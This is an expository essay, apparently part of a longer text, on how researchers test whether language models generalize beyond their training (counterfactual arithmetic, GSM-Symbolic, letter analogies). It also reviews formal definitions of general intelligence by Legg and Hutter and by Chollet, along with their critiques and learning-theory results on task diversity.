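Researchers can't withhold a word such as "jump" from a model trained on the web, so they take a task that models do well and change one of its rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks changed in this way. These included adding two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, giving the results of programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and judging whether chess openings were legal after knights and bishops had swapped places. Easy control questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, checked whether a model had understood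 the change.

GPT-4 usually passed these checks, yet all the models did consistently and substantially worse on the altered tasks. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. A general method of addition would work equally well in base 8 and base 9, so this pattern suggests that the models' accuracy depended on how often they had seen each kind of sum. Giving the models up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it.

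Still, the models did better than chance on most altered tasks, and those that did well on the ordinary tasks tended to do well on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

Wu and colleagues also consider the objection that the altered tasks are harder. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 tend to be longer. People might do worse too, at least under time pressure. They answer with the distinction linguists draw between *competence* and *performance*. People have the competence to add in base 9 because they know how, even if their performance suffers when they are rushed. But the same defence could be made for a model that knows the method and makes slips.

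Repeated attempts can help to show whether a model lacks a method or has one but makes mistakes in using it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, tested eight open *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before they answer, on many arithmetic problems, with 32 attempts at each. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 8 per cent of three-digit sums in base seven right at the first attempt, but got 98 per cent right at least once in 32 attempts. Blind guessing would have got at most about 11 per cent right in 32 attempts, so the model evidently had a working method that it seldom carried out correctly.

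Every model solved every base-ten addition problem, with numbers of up to ten digits, but on average the models failed to solve 40 per cent of base-seven multiplication problems in 32 attempts. One 7-billion-parameter model failed on 6 per cent of the three-digit multiplications and 74 per cent of the four-digit ones. These models date from 2025 and are weaker than the best current ones. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found a similar gap outside arithmetic. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent when problems stated rules that contradict familiar facts.

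A model can also reach the correct answer under an altered rule by using the familiar one. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints model responses to the base-seven sum 66 + 50. One valid method converts the numbers to base ten, adds 48 and 35 to get 83, and converts that back to 146. Another valid method adds the columns directly in base seven, carrying at seven instead of ten.

Slips also affect the results of tests that use longer problems. Bie and colleagues found that leading models of 2025 became less accurate as sums got longer, and they classified the errors. Many occurred in columns that add up to nine or ten, where a model carried when it shouldn't have or failed to carry when it should. For several models, these errors looked roughly independent, as if each such column had the same probability p of going wrong. The probability of getting all n of these columns right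 is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2 per cent, a sum with one such column is right 98 per cent of the time and a sum with fifteen only 74 per cent. So a decline with length doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the rule.

Other errors were less like slips. Models often misaligned the digits of the two numbers before adding them. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it receives digits in groups of three. The rule for addition doesn't depend on that grouping, so GPT-5 was evidently not relying on the rule alone.

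### Changed names, numbers and wording

In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-Symbolic, a test of whether models that solve school mathematics problems can also solve variants of them. As *LPDS* (2026) describes, the test turns 100 problems from the older benchmark GSM8K into templates whose names and numbers can change while the steps of the solution stay the same. For example, if Ann buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils in the original problem, Omar might buy 5 boxes of 14 in a variant.

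*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that adding a single clause lowered accuracy by up to 65 per cent in the original study, and that just reordering the sentences lowered it by over 30 per cent in another. But not every drop in accuracy is a failure of invariance. According to *MathRobust-LV* (2025), two of the GSM-Symbolic variants add one or two steps to the solution, which makes the problems substantively harder.

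Harder arithmetic is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the drop in accuracy when the numbers in a problem change. If it were the main cause, models that run code to calculate should lose less accuracy. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared two methods that run code with step-by-step reasoning in words on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. Reasoning in words had the smallest drop, although the differences were not statistically significant.

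Newer models cope better with superficial changes, although in 2025 *MathRobust-LV* still found a drop in performance for every recent model it tested on GSM-Symbolic. In 2026 *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior* applied seven kinds of change, in increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. The stronger models largely coped with changes of format and wording, but did badly when a change made the problem unsolvable and the right response was to decline. Such a problem looks almost the same as the original but needs a different response, so a model should not treat the two alike.

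### Letter-string analogies

When told that abc changes to abd, most people say that ijk changes to ijl, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with its successor. In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that a large language model solved letter puzzles of this kind about as well as people.

Lewis and Mitchell replied in 2024 with puzzles that were unlikely to have been in the models' training data. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), they shuffled the alphabet or replaced the letters with other symbols. Suppose the new alphabet begins r, k, d, w, p. If rkd changes to rkw, then kdw should change to kdp. People did significantly better than any of the models, whose accuracy fell even with small changes to the alphabet.

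*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that Webb and colleagues defended their result with new evidence that language models can solve simple puzzles with altered alphabets, and concludes that such puzzles can't settle how the models reason. With a shuffled alphabet, the solver has to find each letter's place in an unfamiliar order as well as recognize the relation, so a wrong answer may come from failing at either step.

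It is also debatable which answers are wrong. One typical error was to replace the last letter with a fixed one, which would turn ijk into ijd. The example abc → abd fits this rule as well as it fits the successor rule, which replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. People prefer the successor rule, so the puzzles partly test whether a model shares a human inductive bias. The dispute concerns models from 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

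### Controlling what a model has seen

In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided uncertainty about training data by pretraining small transformers (about 45 million parameters) on artificial data. The models learned two operations on strings of characters. One replaces each character with a fixed partner, and the other moves the first character to the end. After pretraining and a little fine-tuning, the researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers.

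The experiments varied one thing at a time. The table shows how many percentage points reinforcement learning added to the share of exactly correct answers on the new kind of task, with and without examples of that task in pretraining.

| New task | No examples in pretraining | Some examples in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps, after one and two | 0 | 8 to 39 |
| One step, after two and three | 6 | up to 36 |
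| Seven characters, after five and six | 0 | up to 21 |
| Five characters, after six and seven | 0 | 0 |
| A new set of symbols | 0 | up to 30 |
| One of each operation, after pairs of the same one | 0 | up to 10 |

When pretraining included no examples of the new task, reinforcement learning helped only if that task had fewer steps, in this case a single step that was already part of the longer tasks. The model needed very little pretraining data on new combinations. When they made up 2.5 per cent of the data, it got 75 per cent of them right before reinforcement learning began. The model failed on the shorter strings because it produced the wrong number of filler characters used to pad them.

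Ni and colleagues explain the zeros with a formula. Let Q be the probability that the pretrained model answers a question correctly. Reinforcement learning of this type also penalizes moving too far from the pretrained model. At the best balance between the two, the probability of a correct answer is

aQ / (1 − Q + aQ),

where a is larger the weaker the penalty. If a is 100, a Q of 1 per cent rises to about 50 per cent, but a Q of one in a million rises only to about one in ten thousand. If Q is zero, it stays zero.

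However, the formula treats each question separately, so it doesn't cover the possibility that practice on one question raises Q for another, which generalization would require. The experiments test for this effect, but only in small models.

The result for new symbols is also weaker evidence than it looks. The new symbols had partners that matched those of the old ones, as if the model had learned to turn E into R and then had to turn e into r. A person could guess the answer by knowing that e and E are the same letter, but a model that has never seen e has no information linking the two, so learning the rule perfectly would not have been enough. In *In-Context Algebra*, by contrast, the prompt contained enough facts to work out the new symbols, and the models succeeded.

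### What behaviour can show about abstraction

Suppose a system adds correctly in every base from 2 to 16. It may have one rule in which the base is a variable, or a separate procedure for each base. A test in base 23 can distinguish the two if the training data contained no sums in that base. Success would rule out separate procedures, but the system could still be converting to base ten and back. Tests of behaviour work by eliminating explanations in this way. Lee and colleagues' network added numbers that had been missing from its training data, which ruled out filling in a grid but not every other alternative to the school method.

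A low score is also ambiguous, because a system that has the right rule may apply it unreliably. A difference in accuracy between two versions of a task is more informative if the rule gives no reason for it, because a system that used only the rule would do equally well on both. Examples are a difference between yellow and green circles, or between numbers whose length is a multiple of three and other numbers.

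Tests cover a limited range of cases, so saying that a system follows a rule over a particular range is more accurate than saying that it has the rule. The 2023 network could repeat a circle between two and eight times. A lookup table of its training examples could not cover that whole range, but the ordinary meaning of "repeat" is not limited to those numbers.

No amount of success would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's original question, because a mind that stores four sentences as a list also uses all four perfectly. An answer would have to show from a network's structure or training why the ability to understand one sentence brings with it the ability to understand the others.

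## General intelligence defined through generalization

Each test described so far measures one ability, such as combining known parts or following an altered rule. A measure of general intelligence has to cover many abilities and weight each one. Two formal definitions are attempts at such a measure, and both use description length. The first, from 2007, measures how well a system performs across all environments that a computer could simulate. The second, Chollet's from 2019, measures how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into new skills.

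### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed many psychologists' definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, an animal or a program. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a *reward*, a number that indicates how well it is doing. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good agent would notice and change its guess.

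The *universal intelligence* of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ in a set E.

- E contains every environment that a computer program can describe, including random ones such as the coin game, provided that the rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment μ. It lies between 0 and 1.
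- K(μ) is the description length of the environment in bits. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

Suppose there were only three environments, with description lengths of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. A learner that earns half the reward in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the third scores 0.078. Legg and Hutter's example of a specialist is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. They argue that it has less universal intelligence than a very simple learner that only keeps a table of which action has led to the best rewards after each observation.

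The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, because they take the k-th number to be 2k. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests treat 10 as the right answer. They want agents to benefit, on average, from preferring simple explanations, so they give simple environments more weight. A complex environment can still be very easy, for example if it has intricate rules but gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

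*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, because a preference for simplicity is an inductive bias, and the measure's weights guarantee that this bias raises scores whether or not it helps in the real world.

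The agent affects the score only through V, which depends only on what the agent does. Two agents that behave identically therefore get the same score, even if one learned its methods and the other had them built in. Slow learning still lowers the score, because an agent gets little reward while it is finding out what to do. Knowledge of a single complex environment, such as chess, raises the score very little, because that environment has a tiny weight. Knowledge that helps in many environments raises it a lot, with no penalty. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, uses the measure's weights as its initial beliefs about which environment it is in.

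Legg and Hutter accept that, by their definition, an impossibly large lookup table of prepared answers would be highly intelligent if it worked in enough environments. They also see no reason to include computing resources in the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would consider its smaller brain a reason to call it more intelligent.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can find the description length of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as only asymptotically computable, which means that a calculation can approach the value but nobody can tell how close it is. This makes a practical test hard to build. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also be a test, and compare intelligence with randomness. A random sequence has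 no pattern of any kind, which nobody can check completely. But if people defined randomness by a fixed list of checks, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

A second difficulty is that description length depends on the programming language. Suppose a language has a one-bit command for the specialist's environment and needs one more bit than before for every other environment. In the example above, the specialist then scores 0.5 and the modest learner 0.039, reversing their order. Legg and Hutter concede that rankings can change with the language. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the language is simple, but acknowledge that nobody has found an elegant solution.

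### How developers can buy skill

Chollet considers a table of prepared answers a clear case of skill without intelligence. He argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill in two ways, neither of which improves its ability to generalize.

The first is to build in knowledge. An engineer can study a type of IQ test question, work out the method and write it as a program. The program will answer such questions well, but the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. Chollet compares the program to the ink and paper on which somebody has written a proof.

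The second way is to add training data. A program could store situations from a video game, each with the right action, and respond to any new situation by copying the action for the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, it can master any game, but its ability to generalize never improves, because that depends only on its rule for judging similarity. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which played a restricted version of the video game Dota 2, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. It learned from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Within days of the public getting access to it, players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

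If intelligence lies in acquiring skills, then skill at a particular task does not demonstrate it, unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range. Some observers complain that people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. Chollet replies that this complaint confuses a process with its product. Researchers use their intelligence to create a chess program, and the program is what they produce.

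### New to whom, and how new

Chollet calls success in situations new to the system *system-centric generalization*, and success in situations also new to its developers *developer-aware generalization*. For example, if an engineer examines 1,000 photographs and writes fixed rules for sorting them, the program has learned nothing, but its accuracy on photographs the engineer never saw measures developer-aware generalization. The two notions are the same if the developer is treated as part of the system.

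In these terms, the generalization error of learning theory is system-centric because it ignores how much the developer's knowledge contributed to success on new examples. A developer who knows that the answers are sums can choose a hypothesis class that contains little besides addition. The learner will then generalize well from a few examples, as the theory correctly predicts, but much of its success will come from the developer's knowledge.

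Chollet also distinguishes four degrees of generalization:

| Degree | What the system can handle | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with no uncertainty | A tic-tac-toe program that works through every position; a sorting method with a proof that it is correct |
| Local ("robustness") | New examples from a known distribution, for one task or a fixed set of tasks | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs after training on many similar ones |
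| Broad ("flexibility") | A wide category of related tasks, including situations the makers could not foresee | A fully self-driving car; a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Humans, and possibly other intelligent species |

On this scale, a pocket calculator does not generalize at all, even when it adds numbers that nobody has added before. The results of learning theory concern local generalization. The last two degrees are both forms of broad generalization in the wider sense of the term.

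In 2019 Chollet wrote that arguably no AI system had achieved broad generalization, and he compared deep learning models to the program that copies the most similar stored case. His later textbook *Deep Learning with Python* still describes them as curves fitted to large datasets and says they struggle to adapt to novelty. Wei's network for adding very long numbers is hard to describe this way. But Wei had built in an important part of the method, and on Chollet's account such built-in knowledge must be considered when judging how well a system generalizes.

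*Universality*, the ability to handle any task possible in our universe, would be a level above extreme generalization. Chollet does not consider it a reasonable goal, because even human intelligence is specialized. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness, which lets a person run, swim and climb but not function on the surface of Venus. A measure of intelligence should therefore state which range of tasks it covers, and for now Chollet recommends the tasks that matter to humans. Legg and Hutter instead wanted a single scale that does not refer to humans.

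A fair comparison between humans and machines also requires that both start with similar knowledge. Chollet takes this knowledge from the theory of *Core Knowledge* in developmental psychology, which holds that people are born expecting objects to hold together and persist, and expecting some objects to pursue goals. They also have an innate sense of small numbers and basic geometry. In his view, a test for both people and machines should rely only on this knowledge, so it should avoid language and even learned symbols such as arrows. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles on this principle.

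### Chollet's formulas

In words, the definition of intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. The formal version separates the intelligent system from the *skill program* it produces for a task. In training, the system receives situations from the task, responds to them, gets feedback and revises the program. In evaluation, the finished program responds to new situations without further help from the system. The program's average total score in evaluation is its *skill*, and θ is the skill level at which people consider the task solved.

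Let H(x) be the description length of x, and H(x | y) the length of the shortest program that produces x when it receives y as input. The formulas compare three things:

- Sol is the shortest skill program that reaches the level θ in evaluation.
- Train is the shortest skill program that does as well as possible on the training situations.
- Start is the intelligent system before training, including its learning algorithm.

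*Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the best training program and the initial system:

G = H(Sol | Train, Start) / H(Sol).

This is the developer-aware version. The system-centric version leaves out Start. Chollet describes this quantity as the fraction of the solution "explained" by the training program, but the formula gives the fraction left unexplained. Chollet evidently means the formula, because it gives zero when the training program already solves the task.

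*Priors* are the share of the solution that the initial system already contains:

P = (H(Sol) − H(Sol | Start)) / H(Sol).

*Experience* is the relevant new information that the system receives at each step t of training, added up over all steps:

E = Σ [H(Sol | Systemₜ) − H(Sol | Systemₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol).

Irrelevant data add nothing to E, and neither does repetition once the system has absorbed the information. A slow learner accumulates more experience than a fast one from the same lessons. Suppose a lesson contains 30 relevant bits. A learner that absorbs all of them at once has 30 bits of experience, however often the lesson is repeated. A learner that absorbs only 10 bits each time has yet to absorb 30 bits when the first lesson starts, 20 at the second and 10 at the third, so its experience totals 60 bits.

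Intelligence combines these quantities:

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · G / (P + E)].

Here ω is the value that people place on the task, C is a *curriculum* (one possible course of training), and p(C) is its probability. The inner sum covers only the curricula that bring the system to skill level θ, so reaching θ only half the time roughly halves the task's contribution to the score. In a second version, Chollet replaces θ with each system's own highest attainable skill.

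Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long. Two systems, a novice and an expert, are both certain to reach the same skill, and the task has the same value for both, so we can set ω · θ to 1.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization difficulty (G) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Experience (E) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Score, G / (P + E) | 0.86 | 0.22 |

The novice scores almost four times as high as the expert, although they end up equally skilled and the expert needs less training. The score has no upper limit. If the novice had needed 10 bits of experience instead of 50, it would have scored 0.6/0.3, or 2.

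### Whether anyone can compute the score

Chollet's score has the same two weaknesses as universal intelligence because it also relies on description length. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that description length is uncomputable, and that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of it for all strings. Compressing a string gives an upper limit on its description length. But upper limits on the separate lengths don't limit Chollet's score, because it is a ratio whose denominator contains differences between lengths.

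Chollet says that description length is independent of the programming language up to a constant. Gurevich objects that the constant can be arbitrarily large and does not cancel out of a ratio. If H(Sol | Train) is 1 bit and H(Sol) is 100 bits, the difficulty, which is the ratio of the two, is 0.01. In a language that adds a million bits to every description, the difficulty is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or nearly 1.

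This changes the final scores of the novice and the expert. Suppose that in a new language every program begins with the same 50 extra bits. The missing parts of the solution grow from 60 to 110 bits for the novice and from 20 to 70 for the expert. Priors and experience are differences between two lengths, so they still total 70 bits for the novice and 90 for the expert. The scores become 110/70 = 1.57 and 70/90 = 0.78, and the novice's lead shrinks from a factor of almost four to a factor of two. With a million extra bits, generalization difficulty would hardly affect the comparison.

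Gurevich grants that one could, in principle, fix a language with as little built-in information as possible. Chollet proposes using a computable approximation of the formula. For comparing actual systems, he recommends a procedure that requires no description lengths. The tester chooses tasks that all the systems can learn, sets a level of skill that all can reach, and makes sure that they start with similar knowledge. The system that needs the least experience on average counts as the most intelligent. This procedure is much easier to apply, but it leaves two of the formula's main quantities, priors and difficulty, to the test designer's judgement.

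### The choice of tasks

The score also depends on which tasks go into the average. Suppose a narrow learner scores 2 on one task and cannot learn nine others, while a broad learner scores 0.5 on all ten. Over the ten tasks, the narrow learner averages 0.2 and the broad one 0.5. But Chollet's procedure for comparing systems counts only the tasks that both can learn, so the narrow learner scores higher, 2 to 0.5. The procedure therefore does not measure breadth beyond the shared tasks, although breadth is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

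Chollet regards the dependence on scope as unavoidable. He argues that the value of one range of tasks over another is subjective, and that people would not recognize intelligence in a system whose abilities had nothing in common with theirs. Legg and Hutter's measure includes all computable environments, but it doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because somebody still has to choose the language that determines each environment's weight. That choice is harder to see than Chollet's choice of scope.

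### How knowledge lowers the score

Knowledge lowers the expert's score both by increasing the denominator and by limiting the numerator, because the part of the solution that the system already contains cannot add to the difficulty. With priors of 0.7, the difficulty can be at most about 0.3. A system that already contains the whole solution scores zero.

Chollet intends this, because the measure is meant to exclude skill that developers supplied. Knowledge irrelevant to a task barely affects the score. But Chollet also holds that innate knowledge lets people learn so efficiently. He distinguishes several kinds, including assumptions about how to learn, such as the expectation that the world has causes and continuity. He writes that these assumptions are part of intelligence itself, so a test should not correct for them. The formula for priors does not exempt them, because Start includes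 the learning algorithm, and anything in the algorithm that shortens the route to the solution increases P. Chollet acknowledges that the boundary between knowing about the world and knowing how to learn is partly subjective.

Chen (2026) objects in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that children learn better than adults, so a definition based on learning efficiency implies that intelligence declines with age. That contradicts ordinary usage. Legg and Hutter discuss the same case and suggest that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence. Their remark supports Chollet, but under their own formula, performance that comes from experience counts fully toward an adult's intelligence. Chollet can answer that adults have more skill and that the word "intelligence" covers both skill and learning efficiency. Psychologists similarly distinguish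 *fluid* intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, from *crystallized* intelligence, acquired knowledge and skills.

Chen's other example is less convincing. Chen argues that the definition would make AI systems far more intelligent than humans because they can memorize hundreds of thousands of items in a short time. But Chollet's formula measures efficiency by information used, not by time. A system that needs hundreds of thousands of informative examples to learn what a person learns from ten gets a lower score, however quickly it goes through them. Chen also reads Chollet as assuming unlimited data and computing power, but the formula divides by the information the data supply.

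### Simple rules and new situations

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with three points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is a "no" and 0.15 is a "yes", and must then classify −0.1, which is a "yes". One of the shortest rules that fit the first two points is to answer "yes" to positive numbers and "no" to the rest, which gets the third point wrong. A program that stores both points and copies the answer of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is much closer to 0.15 than to −0.75, but this program is longer. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future works against compression.

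This is in tension with the compression bounds for neural networks, in which a short description guarantees a low risk, but it does not strictly contradict them, because those bounds need many examples and apply only to new examples from the same distribution. The example also depends on where zero lies. Copying the nearer point amounts to answering "yes" to every number above −0.3, the midpoint between the two stored points. Measured from that midpoint, the three numbers become −0.45, 0.45 and 0.2, and the rule "yes if positive" gets all of them right. So the example shows that which rule is shortest depends on how one describes the data. It gives no general reason to expect longer rules to work better in new situations.

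A stranger consequence of the formula is that generalization difficulty, and therefore the score, is zero when the shortest program that fits the training data also solves the new cases. If 2k is the shortest rule that fits the earlier sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, a system that finds it scores zero, because the same rule gives the expected continuation. Legg and Hutter treat finding this rule as a standard example of intelligent behaviour. They also describe the *C-Test*, a set of sequence puzzles in which the right explanation is always much simpler than the alternatives. By Chollet's formula, such puzzles would have no generalization difficulty.

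Chollet embraces this result and writes that intelligence "is not curve-fitting". But the result is hard to accept as a general principle, because finding the shortest rule behind a set of observations can take great ingenuity, as it often does in science. The formula measures only how far the shortest training program is from the solution, not how hard it is to find either.

Chollet's more recent work seems closer to the idea that simplicity helps. The description of a 2026 interview on the podcast Lightcone lists "replacing neural nets with compact symbolic programs" among the aims of his company, Ndea. This aim gives compression a much more favourable role than the 2019 example did, though the two do not strictly conflict, because a compact program need not be the shortest one that fits the data.

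### Learning curves

People and machines do not learn at a constant rate. Chen imagines one student who learns quickly at first but slows down after mastering 90 per cent of a subject, and another who starts slowly but learns faster after that point. If intelligence is measured by learning efficiency, which student is more intelligent depends on the level of mastery used as the threshold. Suppose the first student needs 10 lessons to reach 90 per cent and 30 more to reach 95, while the second needs 20 lessons and then 5 more. The first is more efficient at a threshold of 90 per cent, needing 10 lessons rather than 20, but the second is more efficient at 95 per cent, needing 25 rather than 40.

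Chollet's formula adds up all the experience a system needs to reach a fixed level of skill, whatever the shape of the learning curve, so Chen's conclusion that the definition presupposes a constant rate of learning is too strong. Chollet insists on a fixed level because he considers it meaningless to compare the efficiency of systems that end up with very different skills. Still, the example shows that the choice of level can decide the ranking. Reporting the experience needed for several levels would avoid this, but would no longer give a single score.

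Chen adds that many real problems have no agreed right answer, so it is unclear what learning to solve them efficiently would mean. Chollet's framework does need a scoring function for every task, so it can handle essays or business plans only if somebody first decides how to score them.

### Whether this is what intelligence means

Gurevich doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. When Gurevich asked Valiant, the originator of PAC learning, about Chollet's definition, Valiant replied that Chollet has a model and asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. The human intelligence tests that Legg and Hutter survey have a known connection to the real world, because their scores help to predict academic performance. Chollet says that a good test of machine intelligence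 should likewise have a measured relationship with success at real tasks, but his 2019 formula comes with no such evidence.

Chollet offers this definition as a guide for research on flexible AI, not as the "one true" definition. This answers the objection that it leaves out parts of the everyday concept, and it means that someone who uses a different definition is not necessarily wrong.

The choice of definition can decide whether a system counts as generally intelligent. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current AI systems have artificial general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on performance but not under one based on acquiring skills. Aguilera Briones argues that such definitions measure different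 quantities, so better test results alone cannot be expected to settle the disagreement.

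## Whether a new task is just another sample

Chollet treats the ability to cope with new tasks as going beyond the generalization of learning theory. There is a simple argument that the two are the same. Tasks have to come from somewhere, as photographs do, so we can treat them as draws from a distribution. By the usual theorems, a system that does well on enough tasks from that distribution will also do well on new ones. Generalizing to a new task is then ordinary generalization, with whole tasks in place of single examples.

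The invented notation in the notation test is a new kind of problem for a learner that has only seen ordinary sums. But a developer could write a program that invents notations at random, train a learner on 100,000 of them and test it on another from the same program. Lake and Baroni trained their 2023 network similarly, with a new invented language in every puzzle.

### Learning theory with tasks in place of examples

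*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) provides a theory for this case. An ordinary learner receives a hypothesis class and looks for a good model in it. Baxter's learner receives a family of hypothesis classes and looks for one that suits most tasks from a distribution Q, so it learns an inductive bias instead of getting one from a developer. In one experiment that Baxter describes, a program used 400 Japanese characters to learn how to measure the similarity of two images, then used the same measure to learn 2,600 other characters.

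The risk of a class H is now an average over tasks: draw a task from Q, find the model in H that does best on it, and take that model's risk. Suppose the family contains K classes, and the learner has so many examples of each training task that it knows exactly how well each class can do on it. Every task then supplies one number between 0 and 1 for each class, and the finite-class bound applies as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, every class's average over n training tasks is within ε of its average over all tasks if

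n ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

For 1,000 classes and ε = δ = 0.05, that is 2,120 tasks. Baxter's full theorem also covers infinite families and limited numbers of examples. Its constants are much larger, and for the same case it requires about 1.2 million tasks with at least 25,600 examples each.

*Transformers as Algorithms* (Li, Ildiz and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to *in-context learning*, in which a model learns from examples in its prompt. These examples are a small training set, so a transformer that reads them and answers a new question acts as a learning algorithm. Pretraining on a set of tasks selects that algorithm. For the training tasks themselves, the bound on excess risk shrinks as the total number of examples grows. For unseen tasks from the same distribution, the excess risk shrinks only with the number of training tasks, so more data on the old tasks cannot replace more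 tasks. In experiments with linear regression, the error on new tasks depended on the number of training tasks relative to the complexity of a task, and hardly at all on the size of the network, which varied by a factor of up to 64.

### What a score on 120 puzzles establishes

Suppose a system solves 60 per cent of 120 hidden puzzles. If the puzzles are independent draws from everything their makers would produce, and played no part in building the system, then Hoeffding's inequality applies with puzzles as the examples. At 95 per cent confidence, the margin is

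√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 120)) = √(3.689/240) ≈ 0.124.

The system would therefore solve between 47.6 and 72.4 per cent of all puzzles from the same makers. The usual approximation for right-or-wrong answers gives a narrower margin of about 9 points. Reducing the Hoeffding margin to 5 points would take 738 puzzles.

The calculation works even if every puzzle contains an idea that is new to the system. The reduction is attractive because nobody has to define or measure novelty. But the 120 scores give a margin only for puzzles from these makers, not for puzzles that other people write or for tasks that are not puzzles.

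### Evidence from training on many tasks

Experiments confirm that training on enough different tasks can lead to success on new ones. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and their weighted sum plus some noise, and a small transformer had to predict the sum for new inputs.

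When pretraining included only a few dozen weight lists, the transformer behaved as if every new task were one of the old ones. In effect, it averaged the lists it had memorized, giving more weight to those that fitted the examples. With many more lists, it came close to ridge regression, the best possible method for lists from the full distribution. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 lists. Longer training on the same lists moved the transformer towards memorizing below the threshold and towards the general method above it. Doubling the number of weights in each list only about doubled the threshold, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially.

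In that experiment, old and new tasks came from one distribution, as the theory requires. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) dropped this condition in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* They treated a list of ten weights as a direction in ten-dimensional space, pretrained transformers only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one, and tested them on all directions. When the angle was below about 120 degrees, the transformers did well only on directions like those they had trained on. When it was larger, they did about equally well on every direction, including the one opposite the fixed direction.

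Baxter's theorem does not predict this success, because the excluded directions had zero probability in training. Goddard and colleagues point out that the best possible learner for the training distribution would have failed on them, because it would always have guessed a direction inside the training region. Still, the new tasks were closer to the training tasks than this suggests. In ten dimensions, about 94 per cent of directions lie within 120 degrees of any given direction, and each of the others is the exact opposite of one that pretraining covered.

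*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on such success for a simplified transformer. If the training tasks give weight to the first two inputs but never to the third, the model succeeds on new mixtures of the first two, even those that had zero probability in training, but makes errors on tasks where the third input matters. Ordinary transformers need more than training tasks that cover every direction, because even the narrowest region in the experiments of Goddard and colleagues contains ten independent directions. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a transformer unfamiliar kinds of function. It behaved as if it had picked a familiar kind that fitted the examples well and adjusted it to them.

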